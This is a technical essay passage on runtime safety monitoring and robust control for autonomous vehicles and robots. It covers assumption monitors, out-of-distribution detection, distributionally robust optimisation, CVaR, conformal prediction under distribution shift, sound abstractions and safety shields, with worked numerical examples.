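If a safety proof relies on particular assumptions, a monitor can check those directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. (How to derive assumptions that a monitor can check is a separate problem.) Their proof of its safety relies on these six:

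| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| $A_1$ | The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers |
| $A_2$ | It responds to commands as the model predicts |
| $A_3$ | The measured distance to an obstacle is nearly right |
| $A_4$ | The measured distance and heading to the pipeline are nearly right |
| $A_5$ | The detector misses no obstacles |
| $A_6$ | The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there |

Not all of them matter at once. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, it no longer matters whether the detector misses obstacles. If it has detected none, false detections and distance errors don't matter. With $D$ for "an obstacle is detected", the proof therefore applies when

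$$(\neg D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5) \;\vee\; (D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6).$$

The formula in the paper has $A_5$ and $A_6$ the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation and is presumably a slip.

The vehicle can't observe most of these assumptions directly. It has no access to the true distance to an obstacle, for example, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that the measured distance is nearly right. Combining these probabilities is harder. Suppose an obstacle is present and each of the five relevant assumptions holds with 95% probability. Multiplying gives a 77% probability that all five hold, but only if they fail independently, and murky water could make several fail together. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 75%, if no two ever fail at once, to 95%, if they always fail together.

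In this case, multiplying is at most slightly too optimistic. It is much more dangerous for backups, where only one of two assumptions has to hold. In the earlier fog example, multiplying the camera's and lidar's miss rates made a joint failure look a hundred times rarer than it was. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to use training data and simulations to learn how failures depend on each other, but their position paper reports no results.

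If the list of assumptions is complete and the individual probabilities are accurate, the probability that all the assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a violated assumption doesn't always lead to an accident. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a valet-parking system that computes its confidence in an object detector from the observed weather, light and speed. The boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), learned partly from simulation, are not entirely plausible. In certain light, one rule excludes speeds above 44 km/h, while another permits speeds above 57 km/h unless the rain is extremely heavy. A monitor with such rules could compute a higher confidence when the car speeds up.

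Checks can also pass because somebody else prevented the accident. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car records a gap of more than two metres and the monitor logs no problem.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A system can handle an unusual input correctly and still make an error on a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that a network fails to learn because of how engineers tuned its training. The sign is in the training data, so a search for unfamiliar inputs won't reveal the problem.

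Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens in vision-based landing, where a network finds the runway in images taken from an approaching aircraft. They tested three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are inside the operational design domain (ODD). The second flags images whose brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those recorded when it detected the runway correctly.

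The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The percentages in the first three columns are shares of all images, and the last column follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
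| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The first two monitors were barely better than rejecting images at random. The monitor that examines the network's internals was more selective, because it looks for signs of error rather than unusual conditions.

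When Dario and colleagues corrupted the images, the monitor of image properties caught many more errors, but it also rejected many harmless images. With mild noise, the network was still correct on 68% of images, but the monitor rejected practically all of them. With one kind of blur at medium strength, the network failed on 39% of images and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those failures. Dario and colleagues argue that frequent rejections are acceptable for rare corruptions, but conclude that their monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

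The monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones would probably do better. The network was also small, and a detection counted as an error unless it overlapped closely with the true runway. Still, the results are a good reason to judge a monitor by the errors it prevents, since a high score for detecting unusual images might have hidden how little these monitors helped.

### After an alarm

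An alarm helps only if there is something safer to do. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the response before deployment, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to fix the cause. If the alarm concerns a slow change across a fleet, engineers may have time to retrain a network or remove some roads from the ODD, but a car that is already moving has to respond within seconds.

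Some systems follow the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler and more trusted controller takes over when the main one becomes suspect. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that a good response requires knowing the cause of the alarm. A robotaxi with a failing camera may be able to continue slowly using lidar, but switching to a simpler controller does not fix weak brakes.

For a car, the obvious fallback is to stop. The valet-parking system's main safety requirement permits a collision with a pedestrian if the car is stationary. That is reasonable in a car park, where a pedestrian can walk round a stopped car. On a freeway, drivers behind may not expect a stationary car. A robotaxi that stops at the wrong moment could end up on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire engine. An aircraft can't stop in the air. It can abandon a landing and try again, but only while it has fuel. An underwater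 vehicle that stops its motors may drift away in the current.

The base rate also affects how the system should respond to an alarm. If only 0.2% of alarms are correct, stopping at every alarm makes sense only if ignoring a real one is more than 500 times as harmful as a needless stop. Milder responses do less harm when an alarm is false, so weaker evidence can justify them. Slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second cuts the braking distance at 4 m/s² from 50 metres to 28, and gives the car more time to examine whatever caused the alarm. But slowing down can be the wrong compromise when the car should not continue at all, as the flood recall showed.

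Fallbacks rest on assumptions too. The car needs a clear shoulder to pull over, which it may have to find with the same cameras that triggered the alarm, and it needs a data connection and an available staff member to get remote help. A fallback that works for one car may also fail when many cars use it at once. If a dust storm triggered alarms in hundreds of cars within minutes, their requests could overwhelm the remote staff, and the stopped cars could block roads that emergency vehicles need.

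## Can a system be made safe for a whole range of environments?

A monitor responds only after conditions have changed. Designers can also prepare for changes by choosing actions that work acceptably under every model in some range, rather than those that work best under one model. Control engineers learned in the 1970s that the best action for one model can offer little protection if that model is wrong.

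### Optimal control without a safety margin

*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) examines linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a standard method for steering a machine from noisy measurements. An estimator infers the machine's state, and a regulator acts on the estimate. If the machine's equations are linear and the noise is normally distributed with known intensity, no other controller achieves a lower average for the combined total of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort.

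Engineers already knew that the regulator alone, given perfect measurements of the state, stays stable even if the actuator is twice as strong as the model assumes. Doyle's paper showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the regulator has to rely on the estimator.

The proof is a single example, an unstable machine with two state variables. Let $m$ be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model, so that $m = 1$ means the model is right. The optimal regulator and estimator have gains of

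$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

where $q$ is the penalty on deviations and $\sigma$ the intensity of the disturbances. The controlled machine can be stable only if

$$1 + (1-m)\,df > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both gains are 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than modelled makes the machine unstable. The margin shrinks towards zero as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, and it is only about 6% even when they are tiny.

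The controller is still optimal for the machine in the model. But the model treats $m$ as known exactly, and the cost is an average over only the model's noise, so minimising the cost does nothing to protect against errors in $m$.

This doesn't show that most such controllers are fragile. If the designer assumes that very large disturbances enter only through the actuator, the same method gives this machine a controller that can tolerate the actuator losing half its strength. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the estimator's model to gain this kind of tolerance. A deliberately inaccurate model can therefore produce a safer controller than an accurate one, but the designer still has to check the margin separately.

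### From one distribution to a set of distributions

Suppose the robotaxi has to decide how to pass the queue of slow cars. The costs below combine delay and harm in arbitrary units:

| | No car pulls out | A car pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at full speed | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down and pass | 1 | 21 |
| Stay behind the queue | 5 | 5 |

In recorded traffic, a car pulls out on 0.5% of passes. The average costs of passing at full speed, slowing down and passing, and staying behind the queue are therefore 0.5, 1.1 and 5, so a planner that uses this figure passes at full speed. Classical robust optimisation ignores probabilities and compares the worst outcomes, which are 100, 21 and 5, so it keeps the robotaxi behind the queue. If the designer believes only that the probability is at most 3%, the highest possible average costs are 3, 1.6 and 5, and the best choice is to slow down and pass.

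This last approach is distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general problem as

$$\inf_{x \in \mathcal X}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal P}\; \mathbb E_P\big[\ell(x, Z)\big],$$

where $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain conditions and $\ell$ the loss. The ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ contains every probability distribution that the designer treats as possibly the true one. For each decision, the inner step finds the distribution in the set with the highest average loss. The outer step then picks the decision for which that loss is lowest. If the set contains one distribution, this is ordinary optimisation. If it contains every distribution over the possible conditions, it is classical robust optimisation.

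Researchers often describe the inner step as an imaginary adversary's move. Dietterich warns that an unrestricted adversary often leads to very poor solutions, and recommends giving it a budget that limits its total changes. Solving the problem for several budgets shows how much performance is lost with each increase in robustness. In the example, full speed is best if the adversary can't raise the probability above 1.25%. Slowing down is best for limits between 1.25% and 20%, and staying behind is best for higher limits.

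### Reweighting recorded outcomes or reaching new ones

The earliest ambiguity sets, from Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on stock control, contain every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so these sets include many implausible ones. Most newer sets contain the distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, which usually comes from recorded data. The definition of distance then matters as much as the size of the set.

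One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability in the reference. The adversary can therefore only reweight outcomes that have positive probability in the reference. If a designer built such a set from the Aachen recordings, which contain no hard braking, every distribution in it would give emergency stops zero probability, however large the set.

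Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, does allow new outcomes. But it makes no distinction between them, so the adversary can move as much probability to braking at 30 m/s², which no car can do, as to braking at 3 m/s².

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. It therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose that all 200 recorded cars braked at 2 m/s², and that the set has a radius of 0.06 m/s². The adversary can move 6% of the probability from 2 to 3 m/s², or 1% from 2 to 8 m/s², because 0.06 × 1 and 0.01 × 6 both equal 0.06. If braking at 8 m/s² or more causes a loss of 100 and gentler braking causes none, the worst-case average loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

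*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) proves that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, it can be formed by moving each recorded case to a single new position, except that at most one case splits in two. In the braking example, two of the 200 recorded stops become emergency stops. An engineer can judge whether such altered records are plausible.

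Gao and Kleywegt also show how a poor choice of distance can distort a set. They compare the grey levels of a photograph that has lost some contrast with those of the original and of an almost black version. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, so any set around the low-contrast copy that is large enough to include the original also includes the dark version. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the original, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark version. The divergence gets the order wrong because it compares each grey level separately and ignores which levels look alike.

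When the radius is zero, the method relies entirely on the recorded data, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains. As the radius increases, the method relies less on the data, until it becomes classical robust optimisation over all the outcomes the designer has allowed.

The designer still has to say which outcomes are possible and how far apart they are. Braking has a natural scale, but the distance between an empty lane and a lane with a mattress in it is hard to define. If distance is measured in camera pixels, a distant mattress might change the image of an empty road less than a harmless shadow does. If the model has no variable for objects on the road, the set won't include the mattress at any radius. Wasserstein sets can therefore cover conditions that nobody recorded, but only if the model can represent them.

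### Robust planning over many steps

A robotaxi makes a long series of decisions, and each affects the situations it meets later. As in the simulation lemma, let $R(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount on future rewards. A robust planner gives each state and action its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ of possible distributions over the next state. The robust Bellman equation, as in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), then defines the value of each state:

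$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{P \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The planner assumes the worst distribution for each action and picks the action with the best guaranteed value. To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for $V$, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge.

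The equation assumes that the adversary can choose separately in every state and for every action, a property called rectangularity, which is often unrealistic. Suppose a delivery drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A leg takes 8 minutes with a tailwind and 14 with a headwind, so the round trip takes 22 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular model permits a headwind on both legs, so the planner sets aside 28 minutes and will refuse some deliveries that the drone could have completed.

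This error is at least on the safe side, because the rectangular set contains every real possibility as well as the impossible ones. Removing the impossible ones is hard, because without rectangularity even computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known (Grand-Clément, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). Yet *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that uncertainties are often correlated in practice.

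Making a set larger for mathematical convenience can also remove the benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, which guarantees a value of 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with memory can try one action, see the result and choose correctly from then on, which raises the guaranteed value to 4.29.

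The standard theory, however, requires the set to include every mixture of the two environments. The adversary can then pick the even mixture, in which each action works half the time. There is nothing to learn there, so the guaranteed value falls back to 2.37 for both agents.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose a manoeuvre causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.01 and no loss otherwise. Its mean loss is 1. The worst 10% of outcomes consist of the 1% with a loss of 100 and another 9% with no loss, so their average is 10. The mean loss would also be 10 if the probability of losing 100 were 0.1, ten times the modelled probability.

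The same relation holds in general. For a loss $Z$ and a worst share $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi}\; \mathbb E[\xi Z], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb E[\xi] = 1.$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still sum to one. CVaR therefore protects against rare events whose probability the model underestimates. But if the model had assigned the accident a probability of zero, reweighting would leave it at zero, and the CVaR would be zero too.

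Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this to sequences of decisions. Their adversary multiplies the transition probability at each step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, and along every possible path the factors must satisfy

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \eta.$$

They prove that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost with $\alpha = 1/\eta$. This holds because a path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary can increase the probability of any path by at most a factor of $\eta$, which is the limit in the definition of CVaR. A planner that minimises the average cost of the worst 10% of journeys therefore also guards against errors in its transition probabilities, up to a combined factor of ten along any path.

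A shared budget can be much less cautious than a rectangular set. Suppose a collision needs three mishaps in a row, each with a modelled probability of 1%, so the modelled risk is one in a million. If a rectangular set lets the adversary multiply every probability by ten, the risk rises to one in 1,000. With a shared budget of ten for the whole path, it rises only to one in 100,000. The budget is more realistic if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, but not if those errors share a cause. In the earlier fog example, the camera and lidar missed the same pedestrian a hundred times more often than the model predicted, which is far outside a budget of ten.

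Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that crosses a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles and sometimes slips into a random neighbouring cell. They planned one route to minimise average cost and another to minimise the average of the worst 11% of outcomes. They then moved about half of the obstacles by one cell, to imitate errors in the map, and ran each plan 400 times:

| | Failed runs | Average cost of successful runs |
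|---|---|---|
| Planned for average cost | over 120 | 18.1 |
| Planned for CVaR | 5 | 18.9 |

The cautious plan failed about 1% of the time instead of 30%, and its discounted cost was 4% higher. The detour was longer than 4% suggests, because discounting gives later moves less weight. Without discounting, the detour adds roughly ten moves to a route of just under fifty, which still seems worthwhile for so many fewer failures.

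Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this test, because moving an obstacle into a free cell creates a collision that was impossible on the original map, and reweighting can't do that. The cautious plan probably succeeded because it kept the vehicle away from obstacles in case it slipped, and that distance also protected it from errors in the map. Caution about one danger can help with another only when the same response protects against both.

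The planning algorithm in the paper also has a flaw. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it can return a policy that isn't optimal, however finely it divides the range of risk levels. In effect, the algorithm chooses each action based on how the adversary has divided its budget between states, whereas a real policy has to be fixed before the adversary divides it. The algorithm can therefore predict a better result than any real policy can achieve, which is dangerous in a safety method.

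*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the problem to a gap between the value the method computes for a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. This does not affect the equivalence between CVaR and robustness. Hau and colleagues also confirm that the underlying formula correctly evaluates a fixed policy, so a designer can still use it to check a finished plan.

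### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to an existing predictor. Suppose engineers have 999 past predictions of where a neighbouring car would be one second later, all for cases not used in training. They sort the errors and find that the 900th smallest is 40 centimetres. The robotaxi treats every position within 40 centimetres of a new prediction as possible. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900. This guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, but a worse predictor needs a wider margin.

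The 90% is an average over all conditions. The margin might cover 95% of cases in dry weather but only 45% in rain, which averages 90% if 10% of miles are driven in rain. If the company moves its cars to a city where 35% of miles are driven in rain, coverage falls to 77.5%.

Engineers can correct for a change in the inputs if they know how the inputs have changed. In the example, they would count each rainy error 3.5 times, because rain is now 3.5 times as common, and each dry error about 0.72 times. They would then widen the margin until it covers 90% of the weighted total. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that weighting restores the guarantee for any shift, including changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, if engineers know how much more or less likely each case has become. This ratio is easy to get for rain but very hard for a change in how drivers react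 to robotaxis.

If the ratio is unknown, a limit on the total variation between the old and new distributions still gives a weaker guarantee. For a set designed to cover a share $1-\alpha$ of cases, and a shift of at most $\rho$ in total variation, *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that

$$P(\text{covered}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \rho.$$

In the rain example the shift is 0.25, so the formula guarantees 65%, which is correct but well below the actual 77.5%. To guarantee 90% despite a shift of 0.05, engineers can design the set for 95%. This doesn't work at the reliability that safety usually requires. If the shift is more than 0.001, even a set designed to cover everything the old distribution can produce has a guarantee below 99.9%.

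Operators also can't easily estimate $\rho$. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating total variation impractical without knowing the probability densities of both distributions. Real shifts can be very large. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks affected by COVID-19, and in the tasks that failed worst, the share of scores below some threshold changed by 68 to 96 percentage points. Total variation is at least as large as any such change, so for a set designed to cover 90%, the formula would have guaranteed at most 22%.

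Another option is to protect against a whole class of shifts that the engineers choose beforehand. The method in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) approximately keeps its coverage for every shift in that class. If the engineers choose all changes in the mix of dry and rainy miles, they don't need to know how rainy the next city is. But the guarantee does not extend to a change in how people drive in the rain.

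Such protection requires larger prediction sets. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) compared a worst-case method with its own, which uses training to reduce the effect of the shift. On six datasets, the paper's method reduced the gap between promised and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than the worst-case ones. A robotaxi with larger sets has to treat more of the road as possibly occupied, so it will brake more often and find fewer gaps in traffic it can use.

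### Choosing the set

Robust methods replace an assumption about a single distribution with a weaker assumption about a set of distributions. The weaker assumption can still be wrong, but "at most 3% of passes" is much more likely to be right than "exactly 0.5%", and it can lead to a safer choice even when nobody knows the exact figure.

A stronger reply is that engineers can use data to construct the set, rather than guessing a radius, so that it contains the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%. Grand-Clément shows that the resulting policy then achieves its worst-case value over the set with at least that probability. With more data, the set can shrink towards the true distribution, so the designer gives up less performance. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the problem eventually becomes ordinary optimisation under that distribution.

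This reply deals with sampling error but not distribution shift. Suppose a company records 10 emergency stops in 10,000 encounters. A 95% interval for their frequency runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. After a million encounters with 1,000 emergency stops, it runs from 0.094% to 0.106%. If drivers then change their behaviour and the frequency rises to 0.3%, neither interval contains it. The interval from the larger dataset is further from it, so more data about the old environment makes the system less cautious about the new one.

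Gao and Kleywegt raise the more basic difficulty that some events happen at most once, so there may be no true distribution to estimate from data. The first month after a company introduces robotaxis to a city is arguably such an event, since nobody can repeat it to see how often local drivers respond in a given way.

To protect against shift, a designer has to make the set larger than sampling error requires. The designer can choose its size by measuring how much conditions have differed between cities or years and allowing for a change at least that large. This seems better than picking a radius for convenience, but it assumes that the next change will resemble earlier ones, and the arrival of robotaxis may not.

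## How much of the environment must be modelled for safety?

Robust planning protects a system only against changes in the quantities in its model, so designers must still choose those quantities. A detailed model of the arterial road might include every driver's age, mood and destination. Each added factor multiplies the combinations that the data must cover, and a model of that size is very hard to check. A coarse model, with only the positions and speeds of nearby cars, is much easier to check, but it may leave out a cause of harm such as ice. It may also have to allow for so many possible movements that the robotaxi never finds a safe moment to pass.

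Avoiding harm often takes less knowledge than predicting events, which makes it easier to decide how much to model. A robotaxi doesn't need to predict which car will pull out if it can make sure no car could reach it.

### Sound abstraction

An abstraction is a simpler model that merges many states of the environment into one. Let $\alpha$ be the rule that assigns each real state $s$ to an abstract state $\alpha(s)$. For example, $\alpha$ might reduce a whole street scene to the distance and speed of the car ahead. The abstraction is sound for safety if it meets two conditions:

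$$s \xrightarrow{a} s' \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(s) \xrightarrow{a} \alpha(s'), \qquad s \in H \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(s) \in \hat H.$$

An abstract model of the environment can be used to show that harm won't occur if it meets two conditions. First, whenever action $a$ can take the real environment from $s$ to $s'$, the model must allow the corresponding step. Second, every state in the set $H$ of harmful states must correspond to an abstract state that also counts as harmful. Every real sequence of events then has a step-by-step counterpart in the model, so if no sequence the model allows ends in harm, no real one does either. The reverse doesn't hold, because the model may allow events that can't happen. Engineers call such a model a conservative over-approximation.

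*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the example keeps a one-litre margin at each end.

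In the three seconds after the valve opens, the level can rise by at most $3 \times 2 = 6$ litres, so the controller may open it only at 93 litres or below. In the three seconds after it closes, the level can fall by at most 3 litres, so the controller may close it only at 4 litres or above. These two thresholds are enough to keep the tank safe, because an open valve always lets in at least as much as users draw off.

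The abstraction omits the water's temperature, the time of day and the number of people in the shower. It also omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the controller must learn in order to save energy. Leaving out detail slightly reduces performance. For example, if the true inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the controller could safely open the valve at up to 94.5 litres.

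The conclusion depends on the ranges. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, the level can rise by 9 litres, which is enough to overflow a tank at 93 litres. The abstraction is then unsound, because the real environment can take a step that the model doesn't allow.

### Too much caution

A model in which anything can happen next is sound for every environment, but it is useless because no action is safe in it. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) makes this point about dense traffic. In a worst-case model where every other driver wants to hit the automated car, the car will probably have a collision every few seconds.

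Milder forms of the problem cause false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes software that computes a set containing every position a vehicle could reach, then checks whether the set touches an obstacle. If the set is too large, it can touch an obstacle the vehicle could not reach, so the software recomputes the set more precisely in several rounds. This removes some false alarms but takes more computing time.

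*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a simulated one-legged robot could earn rewards for staying upright and for moving forward. A safety mechanism handed control to a backup controller whenever it could not confirm that the backup would still be able to recover. This happened at every step, so the learned controller never acted. The robot stayed perfectly safe and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but it presumably went nowhere, because the backup was a simple balancing controller designed around one standing position.

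### Human behaviour as a set

A planner can predict a driver's behaviour as a probability distribution or as a set of possible actions. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* that plans based on the most likely behaviour, or on a distribution, still lead to collisions when people do something else. For example, if a car pulls out on 0.5% of passes, a planner that considers only the most likely behaviour will predict on every pass that no car will pull out.

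A set-based prediction contains every position the other car could occupy. Suppose the car is at position $x_0$ with speed $v_0$ and can speed up or brake at no more than $a_{\max}$. After $t$ seconds its position along the road lies within

$$x_0 + v_0 t \;\pm\; \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t^2.$$

With a limit of 8 m/s², the margin is 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. A manoeuvre is acceptable if the robotaxi stays clear of all these regions and ends in a state from which it can remain safe. Traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a highway, make the regions smaller. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) also includes road users whom the sensors can't detect, such as a pedestrian who might be standing behind a van.

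Sets suit human behaviour because habits change much faster than physical limits do. If local drivers learn to cut in front of robotaxis, a learned distribution becomes wrong, but their cars still can't brake or turn any harder. Sets also require no assumption about whether drivers act independently, because they include the case in which five cars pull out at once.

A weakness of reachable sets is that they treat an emergency swerve and an ordinary lane change alike, so designers use traffic rules to shrink them. But people break traffic rules, and a set that excluded illegal crossings would have left out Elaine Herzberg's path across the road in Tempe. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* notes that guarantees of this kind, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, are mostly about liability. A car that meets such a guarantee may still crash, even though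 it will not be to blame.

The assumed physical limits can also be optimistic. Krasowski and colleagues train their agent to keep a safe distance, calculated by assuming that both cars can brake at 11.5 m/s² and that the rear car reacts in 0.32 seconds. When both cars travel at 20 m/s, their braking distances are equal, so the required gap is just the 6.4 metres the rear car covers before braking, compared with about 40 metres in the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 8 m/s², it needs 14 metres.

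A planner can use a set-based prediction to determine which manoeuvres are allowed, and a predicted distribution to help pick the one that will probably cause the least delay. An error in the distribution then makes the robotaxi slower or less comfortable, but not unsafe.

### Starting from the system

In introspective environment modelling, Seshia reverses the usual order of work. Engineers normally model the traffic and then check whether the car is safe in it. He proposes to analyse the car first and derive what the traffic must not do. Given a system $S$, a model of its sensors and a safety specification $\Phi$, the task is to find an assumption $\Psi$ such that

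$$S \models (\Psi \Rightarrow \Phi)$$

in every environment that could produce the sensor readings. In words, the system is safe whenever the assumption holds. $\Psi$ may refer only to the car's own state, its sensor readings and its commands, so nobody has to list the contents of the environment.

A useful assumption must also be as weak as possible. The robotaxi would be safe if no other car moved, but that assumption would almost always be false. The car must be able to check the assumption with little computation while it drives. The assumption must also fail well before a collision, so that the car still has time to react.

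Seshia illustrates this with the queue of slow cars. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide, so two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are one metre apart. Car B is one of the two cars close enough to matter. Seshia allows two seconds for the stop, and B can cross the gap in that time only if it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s or more, so this is his limit for B.

Steady braking actually takes four seconds, so B can reach the robotaxi at any sideways speed above 1/4 = 0.25 m/s. The corrected limit for the other car, A, depends on how soon the robotaxi passes it, which the example does not specify.

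A more serious problem with the example is that the robotaxi needs B to stay below the limit for the whole four seconds, but can measure only B's current speed. Suppose B drifts at 0.2 m/s and then swerves at 1.5 m/s, the average sideways speed of a car that crosses a 3-metre lane in two seconds. The monitor detects this at once, but B crosses the gap in two thirds of a second, by which time the robotaxi has slowed only from 20 to about 17 m/s. The example therefore doesn't meet Seshia's own requirement that the assumption fail early enough.

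A limit on B's sideways acceleration would close this gap in theory. If B starts out driving straight, it must accelerate sideways at less than 0.125 m/s² to stay clear for four seconds. A car that obeyed this limit would take almost ten seconds to change lanes, so real drivers would constantly break it. If the robotaxi passes the queue at 5 m/s instead, it can stop in one second and the limit rises to 2 m/s², which permits lane changes as quick as 2.4 seconds. This supports Seshia's suggestion to derive the assumptions and the driving strategy together, because a slower pass makes the robotaxi safe under a much weaker assumption.

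He also shows how a program could derive assumptions automatically. In his example, one car has to keep another in view on a road divided into ten squares, while a third car may get in the way. The program builds a graph of all the ways the other cars can force a failure. It then cuts connections in the graph at least a chosen number of steps before any failure, and each cut becomes a rule about what the other cars must not do next. With one step of warning, it found three rules. If the other cars break one, the system hands control to a human driver.

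Seshia acknowledges that the graph would become far too large for a real road. The sensors in the examples are also much simpler than real ones. Much of the difficulty therefore moves to modelling the sensors, which Seshia considers easier than modelling the environment because there are far fewer types of sensor than types of environment. That is probably right, though a sensor model has to cover everything that can make a sensor give a wrong reading, such as fog, glare or a reflective lorry.

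### Safety shields

A shield uses a simple model to check the actions of a complex controller and blocks those that could lead to harm. The thresholds of 4 and 93 litres form a shield for the tank. To compute a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat control as a game in which the environment may make any move that the abstraction allows. A program finds all the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

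The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it. In both cases the proof covers the shield but not the controller, so the controller can be a neural network of any size.

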